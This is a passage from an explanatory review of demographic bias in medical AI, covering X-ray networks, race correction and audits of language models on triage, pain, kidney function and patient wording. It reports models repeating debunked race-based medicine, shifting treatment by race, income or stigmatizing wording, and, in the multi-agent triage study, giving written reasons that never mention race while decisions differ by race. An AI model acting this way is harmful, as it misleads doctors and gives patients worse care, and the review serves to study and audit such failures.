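In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from the Boston hospital. This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied intensive care patients. Each network predicted one of four labels: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or nothing wrong. The researchers then probed the networks for age, sex and race.

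Networks that encoded patients' age, race or sex more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in the share of ill patients they missed. The correlation between the strength of encoding and the size of the gap was 0.82 for age with the "nothing wrong" label, 0.71 for race with fluid and 0.59 for sex with collapsed lungs. The largest gaps, up to 30 percentage points, were between young adults and people over 80. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, a 2023 preprint by the same team, reported gaps under 2 points for skin images. For retinal disease, the gap was 43 points between age groups and 3 between the sexes.

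Yang and colleagues interpret these correlations as a sign that the networks use demographic shortcuts. Some of the pattern would appear without shortcuts, because even a correct model misses fewer cases in a higher-risk group, as in the simulation by Ladin and colleagues. Older patients, for example, are at higher risk of enlarged hearts, so encoding age better could widen the gap in missed cases between age groups while making predictions more accurate.

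The researchers tried several ways of closing the gaps. Resampling trains the network on equal numbers of patients from each group. GroupDRO puts extra weight on whichever group currently has the worst errors. Adversarial training attaches a second classifier that learns to predict race from the network's internal numbers, and adjusts the network to make those predictions worse while keeping its disease predictions good. All three methods, including the one meant to remove information about race, require a record of each training patient's group.

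These methods worked on images from the same hospital. Ordinary training left a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults in the rate of missed enlarged hearts, and the best methods closed it with little loss in ranking. But for the "nothing wrong" label, gaps in calibration grew as gaps in error rates shrank (the correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race). An imperfect model can't equalise both error rates and calibration across groups that differ in risk, and a doctor who acts on a predicted risk needs that prediction to be well calibrated.

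The gains did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a label and a characteristic. In five, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. One network trained at Stanford had almost no gap between men and women in the share of ill patients it labelled healthy. On the Boston images, that share rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

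Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps on outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data, and adversarial training did best on average. This is the strongest evidence for removing demographic information, and it makes sense if the link between demographics and disease differs from one hospital to the next. The evidence is weaker for race than for age and sex, because only two of the six X-ray collections record race. They account for eight of the 42 comparisons, all on images from Stanford. A hospital would have to repeat the check on its own patients, and Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require tests on outside data.

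### Larger imaging models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone has already trained on a huge collection of images, and add only a small final layer for each disease. In Kim, Kim and colleagues' (2026) *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, the team tested six such models on 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital. To remove a characteristic like race, they in effect subtracted the group's average from each internal number:

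new value = old value − average value in the patient's racial group

They then retrained the final layer and measured how far the c statistic for each of ten findings fell.

| Characteristic | c statistic for predicting it from the image | Average loss in accuracy after removing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

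The models encoded race strongly but hardly relied on it. How closely a characteristic was associated with the finding explained about half of the variation in how much the c statistic fell when that characteristic was removed. Gaps in the c statistic between racial groups averaged 0.069, more than thirty times the loss from removing race, and were not consistently larger in models that relied more on race. One of the two models that relied on race most had the smallest gap. Removing race together with the heart conditions linked to it did not narrow the gap. Kim and colleagues link the gap to how common each finding is in each group.

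The test has two limits. The retrained final layer could make up for the loss of race with other features, so the small drop shows that race added little, but the original layer may still have given it weight. Subtracting averages also leaves some information about race behind. For example, if an internal number is always 0 in one group and equally often −1 or 1 in the other, both groups average 0, but checking whether the number is 0 separates them. After the subtraction, a more flexible classifier predicted race with a c statistic of 0.91. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with a method that removes some of these more complicated patterns, and race and sex still mattered least of the five characteristics they tried.

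Other work on foundation models also distinguishes between encoding demographic traits and performing unequally across groups. Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found that the early layers of one model encoded race most weakly but gave the largest performance gaps between groups. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased sex, race and age together from a model's internal numbers, which narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often the model labelled ill patients healthy. The erasure did not make it harder for an outsider to tell whose images had been in the training data.

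The gaps may also come from a later step, the use of one decision threshold for everybody. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces them to this threshold, using 702,206 images from ten collections. The study tests each hospital separately because three-quarters of its Black test patients come from Boston and three-quarters of its Asian test patients come from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could otherwise look like a difference between races. If the threshold is the cause, removing race information from the network is the wrong fix. A hospital would have to check calibration and thresholds within each group, which again requires knowing patients' race.

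### Four routes for race correction

Images are one case of a wider problem. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, describe four ways race correction enters clinical AI: inputs that already contain a correction, race as an explicit input, proxies for race, and separate models for each race. They argue that the intuitive fix fails in all four, often because earlier bias remains in the data. Cases from kidney care, emergency medicine and imaging show how this can happen.

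Hospital records hold years of kidney estimates that the old equation raised by 16% for Black patients. A developer who recalculates them without the race term also has to replace the diagnosis labels, because these still reflect the old estimates. For example, a Black patient's estimate might fall from 64 to 55, below the cut-off of 60 for kidney disease, while the record still shows no diagnosis or referral from that time. A model trained to predict the recorded diagnoses will learn that an estimate of 55 often comes with healthy kidneys. If other inputs are correlated with race, it can learn that this applies to Black patients in particular.

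Removing race from a model's inputs can make its estimates wrong for a whole group, as it did for heart disease and diabetes. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares emergency department models with and without race and warns that including it may make a model underestimate some groups' chance of admission. The study suggests keeping race for checking a model's fairness. But removing race from the inputs doesn't change the label the model is trained to predict. Admission, like a caesarean, is a doctor's decision, and a model without race still learns from any bias in that decision.

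Developers can leave out a patient's postcode, but they can't remove just the part of an X-ray that carries race. A patient's way of writing can also reveal race. Strongly erasing this information risks removing signs of disease too. An equation with a few inputs can use a better measurement in place of race, as Shah and colleagues did with sitting height for lung function. A neural network's several hundred unnamed numbers have no substitute that is as easy to measure.

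*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* reports that a single network for all patients consistently underestimated Black patients' risk of worsening kidney disease, while separate networks for Black and white patients were well calibrated in each group. Separate networks still need enough patients in every group, and Khor and colleagues did not have enough for their recurrence models.

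## Language models given the same patient with a different race or income

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works from whatever text a user gives it, so nobody selects or removes its inputs the way developers can with a kidney equation. If a doctor pastes in a note that begins "a 45-year-old Black man living in a shelter", the model receives the patient's race and housing along with his symptoms. The model also has no race term that an outsider could read, so researchers have to change such details and see whether the answer changes.

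In a counterfactual test, a researcher gives the model the same case twice with one attribute changed, such as "white" to "Black", and compares the answers. The share of pairs with different answers is the flip rate. Economists tested employers in much the same way in a well-known 2004 study. They sent out matched résumés, and those with white-sounding names got more calls back. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage (deciding which patients a hospital sees first), applies a standard called counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. In medicine, that standard works only when the group makes no difference to the right decision.

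### Chatbots that repeated old formulas

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two doctors checked every answer for debunked claims about race and found some from every chatbot. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes gave a formula for kidney function with the old race term, even when the question didn't mention race, and justified it by claiming that Black people have more muscle. The chatbots gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question was about a Black man or woman. All four described differences in skin thickness between Black and white people that don't exist.

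Some of these failures were worse than others. The skin claims were false, and the kidney formula was two years out of date in the United States. But GPT-4's statement that normal lung volumes are 10–15% lower in Black people matched the race-specific equations that the American Thoracic Society did not advise laboratories to replace until that April.

Zack and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on medical education, diagnosis, treatment plans and the assessment of patients. According to Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, GPT-4 misjudged how conditions are distributed across demographic groups and wrote stereotyped example patients. Its recommendations for referrals and imaging also varied with the patient's race and gender when the clinical details were identical.

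Later models have dropped some of this material. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* put the 2023 questions to Google's Med-PaLM 2, which answered the lung question without race-based content but still showed some of the other faults. A model can also adjust for race without stating that it does. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) invented 20,000 patients, asked three models from 2023 and 2024 to estimate each patient's GFR, and fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 one to the answers.

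| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for a Black patient |
| --- | --- |
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated a white patient's kidney function at 52, it would typically give an otherwise identical Black patient 64, which is above the cut-off for kidney disease. GPT-4's estimates were too high partly for reasons unrelated to race. They averaged 111.7 on invented patients for whom the 2021 equation averaged 92.7. About half of these patients were Black, but even without the race multiplier, GPT-4's average would have been roughly 12% above the equation's.

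### Thirty-two versions of every patient

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a far larger test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They used 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic according to TechTarget, and presented each one in 32 versions, 31 with a social or demographic label and one without. For each version, nine language models recommended how urgently to see the patient, what tests to order, how intensively to treat, and whether to assess the patient's mental health. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports a total of more than 1.7 million outputs.

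*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. All nine models showed these patterns, which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as for other groups, according to *AI health literacy*, or six to seven times as often as clinically indicated, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*.

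The result for Black patients is the opposite of the usual disparity among human doctors, who undertreat them for pain. It can still harm them, because unnecessary invasive procedures carry risks. The income result is closer to bias in the ordinary sense. A CT scan detects a bleed equally well in poor and rich patients, so a model that doesn't recommend the scan because the patient may not be able to pay is no longer basing its recommendation on medical need.

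In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 of these cases and found no improvement over its predecessor, GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 flagged the patient for mental health screening in 100% of cases, compared with 41–73% for GPT-4o.

### Bias or inconsistency

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. This makes it hard to tell how many answers changed because of a patient's demographics. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical licensing questions, with and without a short prefix stating the patient's sex and race (white, Black or Hispanic). The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%.

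The reported rates for single models range from 16.0% for MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B, and average 36%. Every model supplied the same number of comparisons, so the average would match the 20.3% if both measured the same thing. The single-model rates are probably the share of questions on which at least one of the six prefixes changed the answer.

One published case shows why these results are weak evidence about race. In it, a young woman has double vision. MedGemma picked answer A when the question had no prefix and when the prefix described a Black or Hispanic man, but it picked B for white men and for all three groups of women. The prefix also garbled the prompt, which in one version read "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". Purkayastha and colleagues call their design a stress test and don't claim that it isolates the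 effect of race or sex. They also ran the models at a setting that adds randomness, but didn't report how often an answer changed when the prompt stayed the same.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a clinical system's decisions change when the input stays the same. They ran sixteen invented cases through the system ten times each and compared six decisions between runs. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons, from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The models and tasks differed from those behind the 20.3% flip rate, but that rate could be largely inconsistency of this kind.

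The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. If a model says yes to a white patient with probability p and to an otherwise identical Black patient with probability q, then:

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The term in square brackets measures how inconsistent the model's answers would be if it were asked about the same patient twice. The effect of race is squared, so a small effect barely changes the flip rate. Suppose a model offers a painkiller to 50% of white patients and 60% of Black patients. Changing a patient's race would change the answer in 50 cases out of 100, but so would asking about the same white patient twice. The flip rate is the same even though the model offers the drug to ten more patients in every hundred when they are Black.

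The direction of the changes does reveal an effect of race. Of those 50 flips, about 30 favour the Black patient and 20 the white one, whereas pure inconsistency would split them evenly. Omar's main results are also differences in direction, across a great many cases, so random inconsistency is unlikely to explain them. But a model that favours Black patients in some cases and white patients in others can show no overall difference, even though race is changing its answers.

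### A careful test of pain treatment

Young and Matthews designed their study around this problem. They tested 17 models in 24 set-ups. Every set-up was given six cases of acute pain, and most were given another 50 written by a clinician. The cases varied the patient's race (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and sex, and the models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Young and Matthews compared the answers for each patient with those for a white man with the same case, and measured how often each model gave a different answer when nothing in the case had changed.

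After correction for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference. On the clinician's cases, no group's average pain rating was more than 0.17 points from the white man's, which is far too small to matter. The opioid decisions are less certain, because in nine of 238 comparisons the data could not rule out a gap of more than ten percentage points in how often a model offered the drug. When the correction was applied only within each model, six differences remained, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black patients about ten percentage points more often than to white men.

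This looks like an improvement on GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which researchers using the same clinician's cases had found significant differences between race and sex groups. Both models came out before developers routinely trained chatbots on human feedback. Young and Matthews suggest that such training taught later models to be careful when a prompt mentions a race, but they didn't test this. They also tested only the smaller commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked for short answers in a fixed format.

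The design of an early version of the test could hide bias. The cases included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models copied it every time instead of estimating the pain, so their ratings could not differ by race or income.

The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's race did. For the same white man, one small model recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. Even the same model, Gemma 3 12B, recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through an online service than as a compressed copy on a local computer. A hospital that tests one version therefore can't assume the result holds for another.

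### Teams of models in the emergency department

Developers increasingly build clinical systems in which several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, hoping that the copies' errors will cancel out. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether bias cancels out too. The study took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's stated race. Five copies of one model each rated the patient on a five-level triage scale, then read some or all of the others' answers over two rounds of debate. A last step made the decision from their final answers. The study used five model families and connected the copies in four ways, with each copy reading all the others or with the copies arranged in a ring, a chain, or a hub.

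In 57 of the 60 runs, three for each combination, the team triaged the Black version of the patients as more urgent on average. The other three runs showed no gap. The gaps were small, averaging between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level for each combination. A gap of 0.05 would result if the team moved one Black patient in twenty up a level and gave both versions of the rest the same level.

The models were biased before any discussion. Each model on its own changed its triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of paired answers. Ordinary inconsistency could explain that rate, but not the direction of the changes. The Llama model rated the Black patient as more urgent in 99 of its 110 changes, and Phi-4, the least lopsided model, did so in 63 of 89.

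Wang and colleagues also stress that every model had at least one arrangement in which the team's gap matched or exceeded the gap in its members' first answers. This is weaker than it sounds, because when copies of Qwen3 could all read each other, the gap grew only from 0.044 to 0.047, a change of one triage level in one of 360 paired answers. Across the 20 combinations, the gap grew in twelve, shrank in seven and stayed level in one. The evidence is firmer that discussion did not remove the gap. Debate moves outlying answers toward the majority, so it doesn't correct a bias that most of the copies share. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black patient a level more urgent than the white one, and the other two agreed with them after a single round.

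Adding an instruction to be fair at the last step, or deleting every mention of race from what that step read, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the copies' triage numbers already reflected the difference. Telling each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. In an extra run with written reasons, the Black and white versions of the patient got different decisions in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 reasons behind those decisions mentioned race, so a doctor reading them would have seen no sign of the problem.

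Removing race from the case before any copy reads it works, because the two versions are then the same text. Accuracy barely changed, though Wang and colleagues could check it on only 60 cases. They consider this solution trivial and prefer to give each copy a version of the patient with a different race. That cut the gap between copies that saw a Black patient and copies that saw a white one by 67–94% when every copy could read all the others, but it failed in the chain. Their method might help when other details in a note reveal race. For cases like these, where race appears as a single word, deleting the word is simpler and seems to have little effect on accuracy.

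A system that moves Black patients up an emergency queue moves other patients down, so doing this isn't necessarily harmless or fair. The race gap was also a small part of the problem, since the teams' decisions differed from the recorded triage level by an average of 0.7 to 1.0 levels.

### When the answer should change

All of these tests count a changed answer as a fault. That is reasonable for a broken leg, but diabetes risk at a given age and weight differs between groups. A model that gave the same screening advice to a slim young Asian patient and a slim young white patient would pass the test but could be wrong about one of them. A changed answer may also be accurate. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that GPT-3.5 predicted a death rate of 56.5% for white patients and up to 62.3% for Black patients. Whether that difference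 is bias depends on how often such patients actually die, which swapping the race label can't show.

A model can also give the same answer whatever the patient's race and be wrong for everyone. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 137 American doctors surveyed in 2017 on which preventive services a doctor should raise with two patients. One patient was a white woman of 50 and the other a Black man of 45, but their illnesses and family histories also differed, so the study can't isolate the effect of race. The models ranked the services much as the doctors did (average correlation 0.83), but exaggerated one of the doctors' weaknesses. In short visits, 38% of doctors prioritized advice on diet, exercise or weight, compared with 8.8% of the models' answers. A counterfactual test would miss a fault like this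 if it affected patients of every race equally.

Many benchmarks avoid the difficulty by choosing cases in which the attribute shouldn't matter. *FairMedQA* (2025) starts from 801 exam cases whose diagnosis doesn't depend on race, sex or income, removes those details, and adds them back in 4,806 altered versions. Each question has one right answer, so the benchmark can count errors as well as changed answers. Young and Matthews report that twelve models differed in accuracy between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. The altered versions are adversarial, so these figures are better evidence of how much a model's accuracy can be made to differ between groups than of how often it errs in a clinic. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) also uses only tasks where race should not affect the answer, and warns that forcing equal results on other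 tasks may discard clinical features associated with race.

An audit can also check whether a changed decision harms the patient. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues that compared the models' decisions with what happened to the patients. Mentioning homelessness, substance use, a psychiatric history, age or frequent earlier visits led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not. Such an audit is more useful to a hospital than a flip rate, but it requires records of real outcomes, which the care patients received can distort.

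A benchmark outside medicine tests for both kinds of mistake. For *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025, a different team from the triage study) wrote 16,000 questions across eight scenarios, some of which call for treating groups differently. For example, the American military draft applies to men but not women. According to *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), which reuses part of the benchmark, each model gets two scores, one for recognising when different treatment is justified and one for judging when group membership should matter at all. The 2025 study tested ten models and found that the ability to tell when groups should be treated differently is separate from what ordinary fairness tests measure, and that existing methods of reducing bias may make it worse.

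A medical version would need cases with known answers, including some where the answer should stay the same when the patient's demographics change and some where it should differ. It could include a kidney estimate that has to stay the same when the prompt describes the patient as Black, and diabetes advice that has to change when the prompt describes the patient as Asian.

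## Hidden social cues, prompts and rules for general-purpose medical AI

Deleting the patient's race solved the problem in the triage study because race appeared there as a single word. Real patients and notes reveal much more. A man who mentions that he skipped his tablets until payday reveals something about his income, and a note that a woman "claims" to be in pain conveys a doctor's opinion of her. Neither names a group, so a search for demographic words would miss both, much as a developer can't find race in an X-ray. This matters most for general-purpose medical AI systems, which are usually built on a language model and answer many kinds of medical questions instead of computing one score.

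### The same illness in the patient's own words

Researchers usually test language models on cases written in doctors' prose. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) also tested them on cases told in a patient's voice. A language model retold 1,000 cases from MedQA, a public collection of medical exam questions, in three ways: in a clinician's voice, as a first-person account full of worries about money and work, and as a first-person account full of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. The instructions forbade demographic labels. A separate program checked that every original fact survived, and three doctors who read 300 of the retellings found no facts missing or altered.

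Twelve open models then answered the questions. On average they got 63.5% right when the question was in the clinician's voice, 54.6% in the account with money worries and 53.1% in the one with family and tradition. Compared with the clinician's voice, the two accounts led to about 97 more wrong answers per thousand questions on average, and accuracy fell in every model. The models had 3 to 24 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), a size that hospitals can run on their own computers. The larger models were more accurate, but their accuracy fell by just as much.

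One case described a man with Pick's disease, a form of dementia. The clinical version reported no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models diagnosed him correctly. In the third version he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations. Singh and colleagues think the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom. But only two models got the diagnosis right in the version about money worries, so the metaphor is probably not the whole explanation.

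The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the exam questions, about half gave no age in figures, and most added a clinically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The researchers checked whether these differences explained the drop in accuracy. Accuracy still fell by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 10.5) in 106 questions where both patient versions gave the age and added at most one such detail. It also fell by 6.8 points in 84 of the money-worry versions, where the software had copied the whole original question in at the end.

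Messier writing is harder to rule out as a partial cause of the fall. The software wrote the patients' versions with a more random setting than it used for the clinician's version, and the study had no plain retelling at the same setting for comparison. The accounts are also a program's imitation of how patients talk, and the doctors found them less realistic than the clinical ones.

*SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (Choudhury and Saha, 2026) tested the same retellings on three small Qwen models, with 300 cases each. Depending on the model, between 31.67% and 43% of cases had at least one version answered correctly and another answered wrongly. The models ran without randomness, so these differences aren't random variation between runs. But any rewording can change an answer, and the measure counts changes from wrong to right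 as well as from right to wrong, so it is weaker evidence of harm to patients than the fall in accuracy that Singh and colleagues found.

### Doubt and blame in a doctor's notes

The wording of clinical notes can also carry hidden cues. For *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts on medical stigma wrote one neutral note each for patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then swapped in up to 21 phrases that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, without changing the vital signs or laboratory results. For example, a man who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note "is insisting" on it in the altered version.

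Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment options for each patient, scored 0 for the most dismissive, 50 for the two intermediate ones and 100 for the most comprehensive. All nine recommended less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing sentences. A single sentence was enough to shift decisions, and the effect grew as more were added. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment. Among conditions, the effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which no laboratory test can confirm.

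Each note also came in 128 versions that varied the patient's name, age, gender and usually race. These changes affected the answers far less than the wording did. A test that swaps only the race label would therefore have found little wrong with these models. Race can still affect the answers if doctors express doubt about patients of some races more often than others. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical records that reported racial bias in how clinicians judge patients' credibility. Deleting the patient's race from such a record would not remove the words that express doubt.

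The scoring assumes that more treatment is better, which isn't always true. For the patient with sickle cell disease, the top option gave four times as much hydromorphone, a strong opioid, as one of the intermediate options. Some of the stigmatizing phrases also changed the facts. One neutral note says that a patient sometimes needs more oxycodone than prescribed, while the stigmatizing version says that he frequently overuses it and runs out early. A careful doctor might treat those two patients differently. Still, the stigmatizing notes led all the models to treat patients less aggressively, and experiments have found the same effect in human doctors.

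### Rewriting the case before answering

If wording causes the errors, one remedy is to have a program restate the case plainly before the model answers. Singh and colleagues had the model either rewrite the patient's account as a clinical note or extract the facts into a fixed form with fields such as symptoms, test results and medicines. The model then answered without seeing the original account. They also tried asking the model to reason step by step and telling it to ignore how the patient spoke.

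The table gives average accuracy for the eleven models that could complete all these steps. The gap is the accuracy in the clinician's voice minus the average accuracy in the two patients' voices.

| Method | Clinician's voice | Patients' voices | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Told to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
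| Reasoning and that instruction | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Facts extracted into a form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Form plus reasoning and medical tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |
| Rewritten as a clinical note | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

Extracting the facts first halved the gap by making the answers worse for everyone. The form had no field for home remedies or exposures and kept about 73% of the facts in patients' accounts, while the rewritten note kept about 82%. Adding medical calculators and a drug database made the answers worse still.

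Singh and colleagues favour rewriting, which halved the gap and raised accuracy in the patients' voices by 3.9 points. Step-by-step reasoning raised that accuracy by about as much (4.0 points) and also improved the answers in the clinician's voice. Rewriting left a narrower gap only because it didn't improve the clinician's version. Using both might work better than either alone, but the study didn't test that.

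Rewriting also introduced errors. About a third (34%) of the rewritten accounts gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, and half of those ages were off by eight years or more. The models also added a vital sign, laboratory value or drug dose that was not in the original account to 29% of the rewrites of accounts that mentioned money worries and 19% of the others. About one in eight of these invented values matched the original exam question, so the models seem to have memorized some of the questions in training. In an audited sample, each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a right answer by about one percentage point.

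Some models can't do the rewriting. OpenBioLLM 8B, a model tuned for medicine, fell to 10% accuracy because it rarely produced a usable answer. The averages in the table exclude it. Including it changes the average effect of rewriting from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of about 1.2.

Huang and colleagues tried a similar remedy for stigmatizing notes. They took the worst-affected model for each condition and had it rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding. This worked less well than letting the model reason for longer, and neither method removed the effect. One likely reason is that the doctor's opinion is mixed up with the facts. A program can delete a paragraph about family worries and leave the symptoms intact. But if a note describes "poor effort" in a test of how far a joint moves, correcting it requires knowing whether pain stopped the patient, which the note doesn't record.

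### An instruction to consider equity

Some guidance on medical AI instead recommends telling the model to pay attention to social context. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (Mardian and Liu, 2026) tested one-sentence instructions of this kind on 47 models. Each model answered 500 questions from each of four medical question sets under four conditions: no added instruction, an irrelevant instruction, a sensible clinical instruction of similar length, and an instruction about equity, such as one to account for disparities affecting racial minorities and LGBTQ+ patients. Another language model then flagged any answer that introduced a race, sex or social position the question had not stated.

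The share of such answers rose from 0.7% with no instruction to 33.1% with an equity instruction, and it rose in all 47 models. It stayed at 0.7% with the irrelevant instruction. Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the equity instruction was worded.

Most of the additions were harmless. In 91% of cases the model made a general statement about a population, often a correct one. The other figures are much smaller:

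- In 0.71% of the answers given under an equity instruction, or about 670 of 94,000, the model attached an invented detail to the patient.
- In 2.4%, an added demographic detail changed the answer, nearly always to a wrong one.
- In 0.25%, both happened.

One question described a 40-year-old woman with a painless swelling in her neck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis in three of the four test conditions. In the fourth, which included the equity instruction, it factored in how common thyroid diseases are in Black and Hispanic women, though the question didn't state the patient's race, and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

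Overall accuracy fell from 72.8% to 72.0%, a smaller loss than the 2.4% suggests, so either some other answers improved or some of the changed answers would have been wrong anyway. The test also had almost no way to show a benefit, because exam questions have one right answer, which seldom depends on social circumstances. An instruction about equity could do little except distract the model. The results are a good reason not to add such an instruction to every medical question, but they don't show what it would do in a conversation about how a patient will pay for treatment.

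### What a patient can afford and wants

A patient's income doesn't affect whether a head injury needs a scan, but it can affect which drug will work best. Suppose drug A prevents 30 of every 100 heart attacks and costs $200 a month, while drug B prevents 25 and costs $10. If a patient can afford only half the doses of drug A, and the benefit falls in proportion, drug A prevents only 15, so drug B is the better choice. A model that isn't given the patient's income will recommend drug A.

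Singh and colleagues instructed the model to rewrite the patient's account without mentioning finances, work or family pressure. This loses almost nothing on exam questions, because the answers don't depend on those details. In a clinic, it could delete the one sentence that should determine the prescription. Singh and colleagues advise making sure the doctor still sees the patient's own account.

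The neutral notes that Huang and colleagues used are a better model for rewriting. The stigmatizing note about the patient with cirrhosis called him "noncompliant" and put his "trouble" getting to the pharmacy in quotation marks. The neutral version removed the blame but kept his difficulty getting there, which a doctor could solve by having the medicine delivered.

There is a little evidence on whether models act on what patients want. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026), by the doctor Sanjay Basu, not the economist cited earlier, tested four models on two cases based on the records of people on Medicaid, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Each case was given with or without a statement of what the patient wanted. The statements covered six subjects, including cost, risk, and whether quality or length of life mattered more. Each model rated its own recommendation from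 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

All four models acknowledged the patient's preference every time, but their ratings changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but the study's formula gives 13% to 27%. When a preference should have pushed the recommendation in a clear direction, DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved the right way every time, compared with 75% of the time for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 62.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

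The choice of model affected the ratings more than the patient's wishes did. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 3.5 on average, while Claude and Gemini rated theirs 2.0. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average shift any model made in response to a patient's wishes. Because Claude and Gemini started low, their ratings had little room to fall when a patient asked for less treatment, which may explain some of their weaker results.

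This was a pilot study, with two cases, one answer per question and ratings that no doctor checked. A small shift in recommendations may also be right, since a patient with chest discomfort who prefers natural remedies still needs the tests that would detect a heart attack. Basu tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive to the patient's values, using only the chest case. Having it score each treatment against those values raised the share of shifts in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Having it list the values first made its recommendations slightly less responsive.

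These studies gave the model a fixed case description and didn't let it ask questions, so they didn't measure whether it would find out that a patient can't pay before recommending a drug. If the description didn't mention money, the model could recommend a drug the patient couldn't afford.

### The American rule on decision tools

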